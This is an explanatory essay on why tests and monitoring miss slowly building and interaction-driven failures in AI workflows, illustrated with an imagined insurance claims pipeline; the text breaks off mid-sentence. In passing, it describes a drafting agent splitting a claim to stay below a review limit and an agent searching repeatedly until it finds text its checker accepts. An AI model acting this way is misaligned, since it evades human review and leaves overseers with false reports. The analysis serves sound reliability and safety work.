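# Why conventional quality assurance misses gradual, emergent failures in AI systems

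## What quality assurance checks, and what a gradual, emergent failure is

Quality assurance checks whether a product does what its makers intend, both before customers get it and while they use it. In software, engineers do this with tests, reviews that a new version must pass, and monitoring of the running system. They developed these methods mostly for programs that always return the same output for the same input. Many organisations now depend on AI workflows, which are less predictable. An AI workflow is a chain or network of AI models, tools, data stores and people in which the output of one step feeds others. A component is any part that engineers can test or monitor separately. An AI workflow can get worse while every component still passes its checks, and it can do so slowly enough that no week looks different from the week before.

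### A claims workflow

An imaginary insurer handles household claims for water damage in five steps. An extraction model reads what the customer sends, such as a form, photographs or a plumber's invoice, and turns it into a record with fixed fields for policy number, date of loss, cause and amount. A document search uses the record to fetch relevant passages from a store of policy wordings, internal guidelines and letters from past claims. A drafting agent, which is a language model with instructions and access to tools, writes a recommendation and a letter to the customer. A checking agent, a second language model, compares the draft with the record and the passages, then passes it or sends it back. Finally, a human claims handler reads the file and signs off.

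A customer reports a leak under a kitchen sink and attaches an invoice for £1,840. The extraction model records the amount and an escape of water on 27 February. The search returns the clause that covers sudden leaks, the clause that excludes slow seepage, and the £250 excess, the part of any loss that the customer pays. The plumber's note mentions a failed joint, so the drafting agent applies the clause on sudden leaks, subtracts the excess and recommends a payment of £1,590. The checking agent finds that the sum is right and the clause supports the draft. The handler spends two minutes on the file and approves it.

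Insurers already run workflows like this. Allianz's *How Agentic AI Is Transforming Insurance Claims Processing* describes Project Nemo, which the company launched in Australia in July 2025 to handle food spoilage claims under 500 Australian dollars. Seven agents divide the work, including one each for coverage, weather records and fraud. An audit agent summarises their decisions, and a person decides on payment. The file reaches that person within five minutes of the customer submitting the claim. Allianz is also developing agents for motor and health claims with the AI company Anthropic.

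### The conventional checks

The smallest check is the unit test. Google's *Testing for Reliability*, a chapter on how the company keeps its services running, defines it as a test of one separable piece of software in isolation from the rest of the system. An engineer at the insurer might give £1,840 and £250 to the function that subtracts the excess, and check that it returns £1,590. A model's output varies, so it needs a less rigid check. The insurer keeps, say, 500 old claims for which people have agreed the correct record, runs the extraction model on them and counts the matches. *AI Assurance* (Badagi, Sen and colleagues, 2026), a testing strategy from the consultancy Thoughtworks, uses "test" only for pass-or-fail checks and calls the scored kind an "evaluation". Both kinds check whether a component does its own job.

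An integration test checks whether components work together, such as whether the document search can use the records that the extraction model actually produces. Engineers often replace a complicated component with a stand-in whose behaviour they fix in advance, which makes the test quick but hides anything the real component would have done differently. Google's *Lessons Learned from Twenty Years of Site Reliability Engineering* recommends integration tests but adds, citing a Google Calendar outage, that they help little when they do not match how the system is really used.

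A system test runs the whole workflow before deployment, from form to letter, on perhaps 300 old claims with known outcomes. It shows whether the workflow reaches the right decision on the claims the team picked. Google counts performance tests among system tests, and says one of their purposes is to help engineers notice when a response time of 10 milliseconds has become 50 and then 100. Software engineers therefore already check for slow decline, at least in quantities that a clock can measure immediately.

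Regression tests check that a new version still handles what earlier versions could. Whenever the workflow mishandles a claim and the team fixes the cause, they add that claim to a permanent set that every later version must get right. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* describes the question behind these tests as "Does the agent still handle all the tasks it used to?" and says the pass rate should be close to 100%. Because agents vary from run to run, a single pass is weak evidence of reliability. An agent that succeeds on 75% of attempts gets three in a row right only about 42% of the time (0.75³).

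A release check uses such results to decide whether a version is good enough to release and at least as good as the one it replaces. The insurer might require extraction accuracy of at least 98%, a pass on every regression claim, and a system-test score no lower than the baseline, which here is the score of the version now in use. Blocking a bad version keeps its faults from reaching customers. Google cautions that passing tests does not necessarily prove a system is reliable, although failing them generally proves it is unreliable.

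The next check is the staged rollout, or canarying. Google's *Canarying Releases* defines it as a partial, time-limited deployment that is compared with the unchanged remainder, the control. If the new version fails on 20% of requests but receives only 5% of them, the overall failure rate is 1%. For the insurer, the comparison shows whether the new version does visibly worse than the old one on live claims during those few days. Whether a difference is visible depends on the measures used. Google advises choosing perhaps a dozen at most, and for its example web service it prefers response codes and response times. The comparison also has to fit the release schedule, so a team that releases daily cannot run each one for a week.

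An A/B test has the same design but a different aim. ISTQB's *Standard Glossary of Terms used in Software Testing* (2022), from an international board that certifies software testers, describes it as a statistical way of deciding between two components. The insurer might send half its claims to each of two drafting agents and see which half brings fewer complaints. Anthropic notes that such tests take days or weeks to reach statistical significance and cover only changes that a team deploys itself.

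Once a version is in full use, the insurer watches dashboards. Google's *Monitoring Distributed Systems* says a dashboard should answer basic questions about a service and normally includes four "golden signals", which Cisco's *What are the Golden Signals?* lists as latency, traffic, errors and saturation. In the claims workflow, these are the seconds per draft, the claims per hour, the share of calls that fail, and how close the servers are to capacity. Because only a failed call counts as an error, a well-formed letter that refuses a valid claim is recorded as a success.

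Per-component monitoring often tracks each component's accuracy as well. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), a study for the US standards agency NIST that draws on three workshops and 87 papers, distinguishes operational monitoring from functionality monitoring. Operational monitoring checks whether the service stays consistent across its infrastructure, and functionality monitoring checks whether the system continues to work as intended. Functionality is much harder to observe. Anthropic lists "ground truth on how agents actually perform" as an advantage of live monitoring, but also lists as a drawback that it "lacks ground truth for grading". Both can be true because logs record what an agent did but not whether it was right.

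### Drift

Drift is a change over time in a system's inputs, surroundings or behaviour that makes earlier test evidence less valid. Researchers in machine learning have a narrower, mathematical definition. Let X be a claim as it arrives and y the right decision on it. Lu, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Learning under Concept Drift*, a review of more than 130 publications, define concept drift as a change in how likely each pairing of claim and right decision is:

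Pₜ(X, y) ≠ Pₜ₊₁(X, y)

Since P(X, y) = P(X) × P(y | X), either factor can move, or both can.

If only P(X) changes, the model receives a different mix of inputs, but the correct answer for each input stays the same. Lu and colleagues call this virtual drift; others call it data drift. It can still lower accuracy. Suppose the extraction model reads 99% of typed invoices correctly and 90% of handwritten ones. If one invoice in ten is handwritten, its overall accuracy is 98.1%. If a storm brings in small local plumbers and the handwritten share rises to four in ten, accuracy drops to 95.4%, even though the model reads each kind of invoice as well as before.

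If P(y | X) changes, the relation between inputs and right answers has changed. Lu and colleagues call this actual drift, and others call it real drift. For example, if the insurer amends its policy in June to cover seepage behind fitted kitchen units, the same photograph and invoice that should have led to a refusal in May should now lead to a payment. *One or Two Things We know about Concept Drift* (2023), a survey of monitoring methods, describes the link between real drift and a model's measured losses as vague and heavily dependent on the kind of model and the setup.

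Two further kinds of drift fall outside the formula because they change the workflow rather than the claims. One is a change in working practices. In the first month, the handler opens every invoice. By the twelfth, after hundreds of sound drafts, the handler reads only the summary before clicking through. A participant in the NIST workshops used the term "interpretive drift" for how people's behaviour changes as they use an AI system. *The Safety Failures We Are Not Instrumenting* (Kasneci and Kasneci, 2026) describes a similar process, in which people's reliance on a system grows faster with each satisfactory use than their grounds for relying on it. The paper's curve of this process illustrates a hypothesis and does not show measured data.

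The other is a change in the models. The insurer rents its language models from a provider. Badagi and colleagues point out that providers update hosted models without always publishing what they changed, and retire versions within twelve to eighteen months. The model that interprets the insurer's instructions to the drafting agent therefore changes, even though the instructions stay exactly the same.

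Drift also happens at different speeds, and the terms for them can be misleading. *CaDrift* (2026), a paper on generating artificial data streams, distinguishes abrupt drift, which happens in one step, from incremental drift, a slight change at every step. In that literature, "gradual" drift is a period in which old and new patterns both occur before the new one takes over, and "recurrent" drift is the return of an old pattern. Most dictionaries, as *Learning from Data Streams* (2022) notes, reserve the word "drift" for slow processes, and some researchers call an abrupt change a "shift". In the broad sense, drift includes both sudden and slow change. *Learning from Data Streams* excludes foreseeable changes, such as a rise in burst pipes every winter, because they belong to the normal pattern.

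### Label delay

In machine learning, a label is the right answer for a given case, and label delay is the time between a system's output and the moment anyone can know whether that output was right. The arithmetic in a draft letter can be checked immediately, but it can take very long to learn whether the decision itself was right. If an insurer refuses a valid claim, the customer may complain after six weeks and win on appeal after six months, or may give up. Customers who receive too much seldom write in, so an overpayment surfaces at the yearly audit, if the auditors happen to select that file. Rao and colleagues quote research that describes true labels after deployment as "often delayed, costly, or entirely unavailable".

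The delay limits what monitoring can do. The largest family of drift detectors that Lu and colleagues review tracks a model's error rate, which can't be computed without the right answers. If the insurer decides 200 claims a day and learns the right answers after 90 days, it will have made 18,000 decisions with a new version before it can check the first one. The handler's approval is available immediately, but it is not an independent label because the handler has read the draft before judging it. The approval becomes even less independent as the handler reads less.

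### Slow growth, late discovery and interaction

Label delay makes it easy to confuse a failure that develops slowly with one that people are slow to find. Badagi and colleagues call model drift "quiet, gradual and easy to miss", and illustrate it with a travel assistant that is told to recommend non-stop flights first. After an unannounced model update, it sometimes ignores this instruction. Satisfaction scores dip, and the team works out the pattern weeks later. The fault in this example is present from the day of the update, and only its discovery is slow.

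A gradual failure builds up through many small changes, none of which looks like a fault. Every month the insurer's staff add revised policy wordings to the document store and leave the old ones in place. At first, 1% of searches return a clause that is no longer in force. The share rises by 0.3 percentage points a month, too little for anyone to notice, and after two years it is above 8%.

A sudden failure that is discovered late appears as a step on a graph of true quality, unlike a gradual failure. For example, one Tuesday night the provider updates the model behind the drafting agent. From Wednesday the agent reads the exclusion for wear and tear more strictly and refuses 3% of claims that it would have paid the day before. Many complaints arrive two months later, but anyone who had run the same claims before and after the update could have seen the change immediately.

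Gradual and emergent failures are both silent, in that the system keeps running and raises no alarm. An emergent failure comes from how components interact and is not visible in any one of them. Suppose the extraction model is specified to enter the date of the report when a customer gives no date of loss, and the document search is specified to fetch the policy wording in force on the recorded date. A pipe bursts on 30 June, the policy renews on 1 July with the excess raised from £250 to £500, and the customer reports the damage on 2 July without a date. The search returns the new wording, the drafting agent applies it, and the checking agent finds that record, clause and draft agree. The customer gets £250 too little, even though every component has worked as intended. The fault has been in the design since the first day and does not grow. A system test would expose it if somebody had thought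 to include an undated claim close to a renewal.

A failure can be both gradual and emergent. A handler approves a letter that treats a slow leak as a sudden one, and the letter goes into the document store. Months later, the search returns it for a similar claim. The drafting agent cites it, and the checking agent confirms that it exists and supports the draft. Another handler sees a precedent and a passed check, and approves the new letter. The store now holds two such letters. Kasneci and Kasneci warn of stored material that becomes "silently authoritative" like this. The models and software have not changed, and each decision is only a little more generous than earlier ones.

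The thesis to be tested is that conventional checks are necessary but miss deterioration that builds up in small steps, or arises between components, while each component still passes. Many people assert something similar. Badagi and colleagues describe a structural mismatch between quality assurance and AI systems. *Why Most AI Failures Are Systems Failures, Not Model Failures* (Vardhan, 2026) places most failures outside the model but gives no figures. Kasneci and Kasneci present their article as a synthesis, not an estimate of how common such failures are. Anthropic is more hopeful and uses the "Swiss cheese" model from safety engineering, in which each layer of checks has holes and another layer catches what slips through. If that is right, teams might catch most of these failures by running more realistic system tests, more often and on fresh claims, and the problem would be a lack of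 diligence. The thesis needs evidence that such failures get through even where teams use the ordinary checks well.

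## Theory: why correct components do not guarantee a correct system

Missile engineers ran into this problem in the 1950s. According to NASA's *Introduction to System Safety* (2013), each designer, manager and engineer on the Atlas and Titan programmes was responsible for the reliability of one component or subsystem, but nobody was specifically responsible for the safety of the whole missile. Problems arose at the interfaces, and the discipline of system safety developed in response. Much of the theory behind the thesis comes from that discipline and from later studies of accidents.

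### Accidents in which nothing breaks

In *Engineering a Safer World* (2011), Nancy Leveson, a professor of aeronautics at MIT, argues that correct components do not guarantee a correct system. She defines a failure as a component's inability to perform its intended function, as set by its requirements. A component that meets its requirements has therefore not failed, even when those requirements are wrong for the system around it. In her example, the Mars Polar Lander's landing legs gave off spurious signals as they deployed during the descent, which was normal. The onboard software, as specified, treated these signals as a landing and shut down the descent engines while the craft was still in the air. The spacecraft crashed even though the legs and the software both met their requirements.

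Leveson calls this a component interaction accident. The insurer's undated claim for a burst pipe has the same structure. A more reliable extraction model would not prevent the error, because it would only enter the wrong date more consistently.

Reliability is the probability that something meets its requirements over a given time and under given conditions, whereas safety is the absence of unacceptable losses. Either can exist without the other. A chemical plant can reliably make its product while leaking toxic material. Engineers can build a safe system from unreliable parts if they design it so that a component failure does not create a dangerous state. This is encouraging for AI workflows, whose components are seldom very reliable. If the insurer had a person handle every claim that lacked a date of loss, the workflow would become safer even though no component had improved.

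The sociologist Charles Perrow tried to identify the systems most prone to such accidents by charting them, in *Normal Accidents*, according to their complexity and coupling. PSNet's *Normal Accidents* (2019), a summary for readers in health care, explains that a system is complex when no single operator can immediately foresee an action's consequences. It is tightly coupled when its processes depend on timing and are hard to interrupt once begun. A dam is tightly coupled but simple, so a broken part makes others fail in a way anyone can understand. A university is complex but loosely coupled, which leaves time to correct errors. The claims workflow is complex because an approved letter can return months later as a precedent. How tightly coupled it is depends on the insurer, since errors are harder to stop if payments leave within minutes of approval than if they wait overnight.

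Perrow concludes that accidents in complex, tightly coupled systems are inevitable, and that extra warnings and safeguards can create new kinds of accident by adding complexity. At Chernobyl, tests of a new safety system helped cause the meltdown. The insurer therefore has reason to ask what else changes when it adds a checking agent, since the handler may then read less carefully. Whether the agent does more harm than good depends on how many errors it catches and how much less carefully the handler reads, and the theory doesn't quantify either.

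### How safe practice drifts

The lander's fault was in the design from the start, but a well-designed system can also become dangerous later, as Rasmussen (1997) explains in *Risk management in a dynamic society*. People at work have some freedom in how they do a task, within three boundaries: the organisation must stay solvent, the workload must be tolerable, and the work must be safe. Management pushes people away from bankruptcy and towards efficiency, while staff look for ways to save effort. Both pressures move everyday practice towards the boundary of safe work, which, unlike the other two, is often invisible to the people approaching it.

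In Rasmussen's analysis of the ferry that capsized at Zeebrugge, decisions about cargo, passenger numbers, schedules and harbour design had each made sense to the department that made them. Together they left an unstable ship with a hurried crew, and nobody involved could see the complete picture. He argues that if the final mistake had not happened, some other ordinary variation would probably have triggered the accident on another day.

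Backup defences make this harder to notice, because weakening one has no immediate visible effect. Suppose the drafting agent is wrong on 5% of claims, the checking agent catches 95% of the wrong drafts, and an attentive handler catches 80% of the rest. At 200 claims a day, one wrong letter goes out every ten days. If the handler comes to rely on the checking agent and stops reading, the rate rises to one every two days, but complaints take weeks to arrive. A manager who believes the handler still reads everything then switches to a cheaper checking agent that catches 80% of wrong drafts. Now two wrong letters go out every day, twenty times the original rate.

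Sidney Dekker, a researcher in aviation safety, calls this movement "drift into failure". His *Why we need new accident models* attributes it partly to lopsided feedback. The time or money a shortcut saves is immediate and measurable, but an organisation can't easily measure how much safety it has given up. When nothing goes wrong, people take that as proof that the shortcut was safe and use it as the starting point for the next one. Airline maintenance intervals lengthened in this way before the Alaska Airlines crash of 2000. Dekker argues that incident reports don't help much because staff report departures from normal practice, and by then the shortcut is normal practice.

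These accounts start with an accident and work backwards, so they cannot show how many organisations took similar steps and came to no harm. *Drift into Failure, an obsolete Construct* (2018) objects that explanations of this type judge people against a predefined idea of rational and optimal decisions. *Modeling Rasmussen's Dynamic Modeling Problem* describes a computer simulation in which the pressures Rasmussen named produce the drift he described. This shows that the mechanism is coherent, but not how common it is.

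### Entanglement in machine learning

*Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems* (Sculley, Holt and colleagues, 2015), a paper by Google engineers, describes a version of the problem that is specific to machine learning. In conventional software, engineers can rewrite one module without affecting the others as long as it keeps the agreed interface. A trained model lacks this protection because its behaviour depends on statistical patterns across all its inputs. If the typical values of one input shift, the weight that the model should give to every other input may change too. The paper calls this the CACE principle, "Changing Anything Changes Everything".

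Improving one component can therefore make the whole system worse. Suppose the insurer's extraction model has always recorded invoice amounts without value added tax, and someone long ago told the drafting agent to add 20%. For a £1,200 invoice, the model records £1,000 and the agent correctly arrives at £1,200. A new extraction model records the full £1,200, scores higher on its own test and passes its release check. The drafting agent still adds 20% and arrives at £1,440. Sculley and colleagues call a chain of such fixes a correction cascade. It can lead to a deadlock in which any improvement to a single component makes the whole system worse. Their cases involve models that a company trains itself. The insurer rents its language models, but its staff have written instructions to fit the behaviour of the other components, which creates the same dependence.

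Another problem is the undeclared consumer, a system that uses a model's output without the knowledge of the team that runs the model. For instance, the insurer's pricing department might find the extraction model's "cause of damage" field in a log and start using it to set premiums. When the claims team later splits "escape of water" into four categories, the premiums go wrong even though every claims test passes. The claims team cannot test for effects on a user it doesn't know about. Sculley and colleagues recommend restricting access to outputs so that users have to identify themselves.

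Feedback loops are harder to control. In a direct loop, a model influences the data it will later learn from, much as the insurer's approved letters shape later drafts. In a hidden loop, two systems influence each other through the outside world. Sculley and colleagues describe a web page where one system picks the products and another picks the reviews. Improving one changes what visitors click on, which changes how the other behaves. Such loops are harder to detect when they act slowly, for example because the models are rarely updated. The paper reports experience and contains no measurements, so it supports the claim that these mechanisms exist in large companies but does not show how often they occur.

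### From predictions to actions

Agents have since extended the problem from single predictions to long sequences of actions. *Recoverability-Centered Trajectory Governance for Long-Horizon Clinical AI Agents* (Liu and Liu, 2026) illustrates this with an invented patient who takes the blood thinner warfarin and is travelling when a blood test falls due. An agent postpones the test, as its protocol allows, continues the usual dose, reports that the last result was fine, and closes the task. Each action is defensible, but if closing the task deletes the only reminder, the test may never happen.

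*Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (Pan, Hong and Xie, 2026) gives a shorter example in which a maintenance assistant retrieves an outdated procedure, a language model presents it as current, and a technician follows it. Kasneci and Kasneci add that such failures can weaken people's ability to notice and correct errors. If so, people become less able to catch errors as they accumulate, whereas the errors in the missile programmes did not affect the inspectors' ability to find them.

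Mirto, D'Agati and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Component Testing*, a review of 262 papers, argue that the thing to validate is therefore the trajectory, the whole sequence of steps from start to finish:

τ = ((s₀, a₀, m₀), …, (s_T, a_T, m_T))

At each step, s is the state of the system and its surroundings, a is the action, and m is the information needed to reconstruct the step later, such as the time and the document version. In the claims workflow, s might be the record plus the passages retrieved so far, and a might be a second search. A team can test every action in isolation and still miss an unsafe order of actions. The review lists five mismatches between classical testing and agents, all of which appear in the claims workflow.

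The determinacy mismatch arises because classical testing relies on the same input giving the same result, or a predictably equivalent one, while an AI system can vary between runs. If the team runs the kitchen-sink claim ten times, the drafting agent may consult the internal guidelines in seven runs and skip them in three, and no two letters will have the same wording. The team has to decide which variation to accept. It might allow any polite wording but require every run to give the figure of £1,590 and check the seepage exclusion.

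The decomposition mismatch is the most directly relevant to the thesis. Classical testing evaluates a system by testing its components and a limited set of their interactions. With agents, failures often arise from how the steps are combined. Suppose the checking agent returns a draft because no passage supports its claim. The drafting agent searches again with different words until it finds a passage that the checking agent accepts. The search and the check both work, but the loop between them selects for passages that get past the checking agent, and after enough attempts it will find one even for a weak claim.

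The specification mismatch concerns requirements. "Refer unusual claims to a person" is harder to test than "Subtract the excess from the invoice", because anyone can work out the right answer to the subtraction but nobody can list every unusual claim in advance. Mirto and colleagues suggest setting firm limits during operation and testing with realistic scenarios. The insurer could forbid the workflow to refuse any claim above £5,000 without human review, and test referral on unusual cases that experienced handlers have compiled.

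In an environment mismatch, the test setting is more stable than the real one. The team tests on 300 old claims with a fixed copy of the document store. In live use, the store changes, outside services respond late, and customers react to what the workflow does. A customer whose claim is refused may resubmit it with "sudden" in place of "slow", but the old claims in the test set stay the same after a refusal.

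Finally, the temporal mismatch arises because, in classical testing, a team establishes correctness before release. A release check in January covers the documents, model version and handler's habits of that month. By September, the store holds eight months of the workflow's own letters. The January pass is still on file, although the workflow has changed since the check.

Mirto and colleagues present the list as their own synthesis and say that it describes classical testing in simplified terms. They also acknowledge that evidence about whole trajectories from deployed agents is scarce. The list is therefore useful for finding gaps in a test plan, but it does not show how much damage each gap causes.

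### Six ways in which groups of agents fail

Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2025) examine the interactions between agents in *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems*, a guide written for the Gradient Institute, an Australian research organisation. The guide covers agents that a single organisation configures and controls, as the insurer does. Their premise is that "a collection of safe agents does not guarantee a safe collection of agents". They identify six failure modes, shown in the table as they apply to the claims workflow.

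| Failure mode | What happens | Example in the claims workflow |
|---|---|---|
| Cascading reliability failure | One agent makes an unexpected error and later agents build on it | The extraction model reads £1,840 as £18,400, and the drafting agent bases the payment on it |
| Communication failure | Two agents attach different meanings to the same message | The record says "leak stopped" after a temporary repair, and the drafting agent treats the repair as complete |
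| Monoculture collapse | Agents that run on the same or similar models share blind spots | The drafting and checking agents misread the same double negative in an exclusion |
| Conformity bias | Agents adopt and reinforce one another's errors | The checking agent passes a confident draft that it would have contradicted if it had assessed the claim first |
| Deficient theory of mind | An agent works from a wrong picture of what others know or will do | The drafting agent leaves out a doubt about the invoice that the handler has no other way to learn of |
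| Mixed motives | Agents pursue targets that conflict | The drafting agent, scored on speed, splits a large claim into two to stay below a review limit |

In the guide's example of a cascade, a forecasting agent misreads 10.5K units on a chart as 105K. Other agents then order materials, rearrange the factory's schedule and book lorries for the larger number. The guide's examples are hypothetical and it gives no rates, but it ranks exposure by type of system. Where one central agent directs several specialists, the first three modes in the table are more serious than the other three, which become more serious as agents organise themselves. A fixed chain such as the claims workflow is closer to the centrally directed case.

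Monoculture and conformity both produce agreement that looks like confirmation, but they have different causes and need different remedies. Agents with a shared blind spot make the same error even if they never communicate, while conformity requires one agent to see another's conclusion. Having the insurer's checking agent assess each claim before it saw the draft would reduce conformity but leave the shared blind spots in place. Using another company's model for the check would only partly address the shared blind spots because, as Reid and colleagues point out, different models often have similar designs and overlapping training data.

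### Two calculations

Simple arithmetic shows how much these interactions can matter. Suppose a workflow has twenty steps, each step succeeds 99% of the time, errors are independent, and the result is right only if every step succeeds. The chance of a right result is

0.99²⁰ ≈ 0.82

Suppose a workflow runs twenty components in sequence, and a failure in any one makes the result wrong. If each component is right 99% of the time and failures are independent, the workflow fails on almost one case in five. If the release check requires only 98% from each component, all twenty can pass while the workflow gets 67% of cases right (0.98²⁰). For the workflow to reach 99%, each component would have to fail no more than about once in 2,000 attempts.

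This calculation assumes that errors are independent and that later steps never repair them, and both assumptions can be wrong. If the errors all fall on the same difficult cases, the twenty steps succeed together 99% of the time. If they never fall on the same case, the figure is 80%, so assuming independence gives nearly the worst result for a chain. If errors are independent but later steps repair half of them, the success rate rises to about 90% (0.995²⁰), and if they repair nine in ten, it rises to 98% (0.999²⁰). The result therefore depends heavily on how often errors coincide and how often later steps correct them, which component tests don't measure.

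Coinciding errors are harmless in a chain but dangerous in a check. Suppose the drafting agent and the checking agent each misjudge 5% of claims, and a wrong letter gets past both only when they misjudge the same claim. If their errors are independent, this happens on

0.05 × 0.05 = 0.0025

or 0.25% of claims. If their errors coincide completely, it happens on 5%. Out of 10,000 claims, 25 wrong letters reach the handler in one case and 500 in the other, and both accuracy dashboards show 95% throughout. Partial overlap is costly too. With a correlation of ρ between the two agents' errors, the joint error rate is 0.05² + ρ × 0.05 × 0.95, so a correlation of 0.3 raises it from 0.25% to about 1.7%.

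The rate of disagreement between the agents would fall from 9.5% of claims with independent errors to zero with fully coinciding errors. A team that tracks how often the checking agent sends drafts back would see this drop and could easily mistake it for an improvement in the drafts.

Experiments cited by Pan and colleagues found that agents on the same model tend to fail together, but errors can also coincide for other reasons. The insurer's checking agent never sees the invoice, so however good it is, it cannot catch an amount that the extraction model misread. Pan and colleagues also report a theoretical result by Ao, Gao and Simchi-Levi that fits this case. A chain of agents that receives no new outside information can do worse than a single ideal decision-maker with the same information, because handovers between agents distort the evidence. Checking the record against the invoice is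 more useful than having another agent read the record again.

### What classical engineering already covers

Competent test engineers have rarely relied on component tests alone. The field of system safety is about seventy years old, and integration and system tests are designed to check more than single components. A system test on 300 claims would easily expose fully coinciding errors, since about 15 wrong letters would get past both agents, compared with fewer than one if their errors were independent. A correlation of 0.1 would be hard to detect, because only about two would get past. The theory is therefore a strong argument against relying on component tests and per-component monitoring, but a weaker one against a full set of conventional checks.

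Mirto and colleagues largely accept this. They note that practitioners of classical quality assurance never assumed that evidence about components automatically supports claims about the whole system. Testers of concurrent software have long dealt with programs that behave differently from run to run, and engineers of physical control systems have long dealt with delays, outdated readings and changing surroundings.

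They consider three properties of agents new, or newly severe. Agents choose from an open-ended range of actions, so nobody can list all the acceptable sequences of actions, and any automatic check of correctness is incomplete. Their components communicate in ordinary language, which serves as a contract that nobody has formally specified and that can change without notice. For example, the phrase "leak stopped" has no definition that a test could enforce, and its effect on the drafting agent may change with the next model update. Agents also have memory that changes with use, so the same claim can get a different answer depending on what the workflow handled before.

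The older methods are still useful within narrower limits. Component tests suit parts with stable inputs and outputs, such as the function that subtracts the excess. Contract tests, which check that two pieces of software exchange data in the agreed form, suit the fixed fields of the claim record. Change control has to cover model versions and tool definitions as well as code. Mirto and colleagues also keep fault injection, in which engineers deliberately introduce errors and observe the effects. The insurer could put wrong dates into 200 test records and count how many reach the final letter, which would measure the correction rate missing from the first calculation. The result would apply only to wrong dates, and would hold only until somebody changed a model, an instruction or the document store.

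## Theory: why slow change passes tests, release checks and alarms

A test of the whole workflow can expose faults between components, but it covers a limited number of cases and describes the workflow only on the day of the test. How far quality has to fall before a team notices depends on how many cases the team tests, what it compares the results with, and when it raises an alarm. There is little research on this for AI agents. Of the 262 papers in the review by Mirto and colleagues, only 14 deal mainly with whether evidence stays valid over time, while 105 deal with agents' behaviour. Most of the relevant theory comes from software reliability, drug trials and factory statistics.

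### What a perfect test score proves

Suppose the insurer's workflow handles 300 test claims without an error. If its true error rate is p and the claims are independent, the chance of such a result is (1 − p)³⁰⁰. The 95% upper bound on the error rate is the value of p at which this chance drops to 5%:

(1 − p)³⁰⁰ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 0.01

A perfect score is therefore compatible with an error rate of about 1%, which at 200 claims a day means about two wrong letters a day. The upper bound on the error rate is roughly 3 divided by the number of error-free test claims, so lowering it to 0.1% takes about 3,000 of them. The test claims also have to resemble the ones customers send in, because running the kitchen-sink claim 300 times would reveal very little about how the system handles burst pipes.

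Engineers of aircraft software face an extreme form of this limit. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), consider a system that is allowed a one-in-a-billion chance of failing on a ten-hour mission, so its mean time to failure μ is about ten billion hours. If testers run n copies at once and stop after r failures, the expected duration of the test is μr/n. Even a single failure, which is too few for a dependable estimate, would take on average more than a million years to observe with one copy and 114 years with 10,000. Removing bugs during testing doesn't shorten this enough. Extrapolating from the debugging records of six programs, Butler and Finelli estimated that finding the last bug that had to be removed would take between 45,000 and 680,000 years.

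An insurer can tolerate far more than one error in a billion, and Butler and Finelli concede that slow systems are easier to test. If a system receives one input a day and testers can run each input in a tenth of a second, the testing time falls from a million years to 1.3 years. They call this estimate optimistic, partly because testers must also determine whether each answer is right. That objection applies fully to the claims workflow, because a trained person takes much longer to judge a letter than the drafting agent takes to write it.

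Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, ask what a tester should believe after a period without failures. For someone who starts with no other knowledge, the probability that a program which has run for t₀ hours without failing will run for another t hours is

t₀ / (t₀ + t)

This equals one half when t = t₀. For claims, 300 correct results give roughly an even chance that the next 300 will all be correct. Greater confidence requires other evidence, such as a good record with similar products, but a short record adds little. After n successes in n attempts, again with no other knowledge, the expected chance of another success is (n + 1)/(n + 2). For a team whose last ten model updates all went well, this leaves a one in twelve chance that the next one goes wrong.

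Longer testing also brings diminishing returns, because the faults that show up most often get fixed first. In one command and control system that Littlewood and Strigini examined, nearly twelve times as much testing produced less than four times the mean time to failure. A repair can also introduce a new fault, and running the repaired program for a long time seems to be the only way to regain confidence in it. Similarly, when the insurer's provider updates a model, the 300 clean results from the old model lose much of their value. Later in the same debate, Bishop accepted in *Does Software have to be Ultra Reliable in Safety Critical Systems?* that testing can put an upper bound on the rate of unsafe failures, but not one low enough for avionics.

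These calculations all assume that the failure rate is constant. Butler and Finelli point out in a footnote that a system whose failure rate changes with running time needs even more testing, because testers would have to put it into the state it reaches at each point in time and test it there. A missile battery in the Gulf War had a fault that made its failure rate change with running time.

### The Patriot's clock

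On 25 February 1991, a Patriot air defence battery at Dhahran in Saudi Arabia failed to track an Iraqi Scud missile, which hit a barracks and killed 28 American soldiers. The official account is *Patriot Missile Defense* (1992), by the General Accounting Office, which does audits for the US Congress. After the Patriot's radar detects a missile, the computer predicts where the missile will appear next and examines only that area, called the range gate. The prediction depends on the missile's speed and the time. The computer counted time in whole tenths of a second. When it converted this count for the calculation, its 24-bit registers cut off some of the digits, which caused an error that grew in proportion to how long the system had been running.

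| Hours of continuous operation | Clock error (seconds) | Shift of the range gate (metres) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0034 | 7 |
| 8 | 0.0275 | 55 |
| 20 | 0.0687 | 137 |
| 48 | 0.1648 | 330 |
| 100 | 0.3433 | 687 |

After one hour of operation, the target is seven metres from the centre of the gate and the battery works. After about 20 hours, the target is outside the gate. The battery at Dhahran had been running for over 100 hours. The Army had designed the Patriot to move around Europe and operate for only a few hours in one place, so a test that matched the intended use would have passed.

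The Army did have a warning, however, in data that Israeli crews recorded from their Patriots. American commanders avoided recording data because they feared that the recorders could shut the system down. The Israeli data reached the Patriot project office in Alabama on 11 February and showed that the range gate had shifted by 20% after eight hours. The system loses its target at a 50% shift, which it would reach after 20 hours at the same rate. GAO found that Army officials confirmed the loss of accuracy but did not use the data to work out this limit. They assumed that other crews were not running their systems for eight hours or more.

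The office released corrected software on 16 February and warned users on 21 February about "very long run times", without specifying how long. The correction arrived in Dhahran on 26 February, the day after the attack. Until then, crews could have removed the error by restarting the computer every few hours. Each restart took 60 to 90 seconds. The Army did not run an endurance test until after the attack.

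The Patriot was an easy case because its error grew linearly and a restart reset it to zero. An AI workflow seldom declines so regularly, and restarting the insurer's software would not remove the generous letters from the document store. Even in the Patriot's shorter runs, anyone who measured the error at one hour and at eight could see it growing. A test that checks only whether the target is inside the gate hides that growth until the error is close to the limit.

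### How many cases a comparison needs

Measuring a decline is harder when the results are noisy. Suppose the old version of the workflow gets 90% of claims right and the new one 89%. The team wants at most a 5% risk of reporting a difference where there is none (the significance level) and an 80% chance of detecting the real one (the power). If it tests each version on a separate random sample, the number of cases per version is

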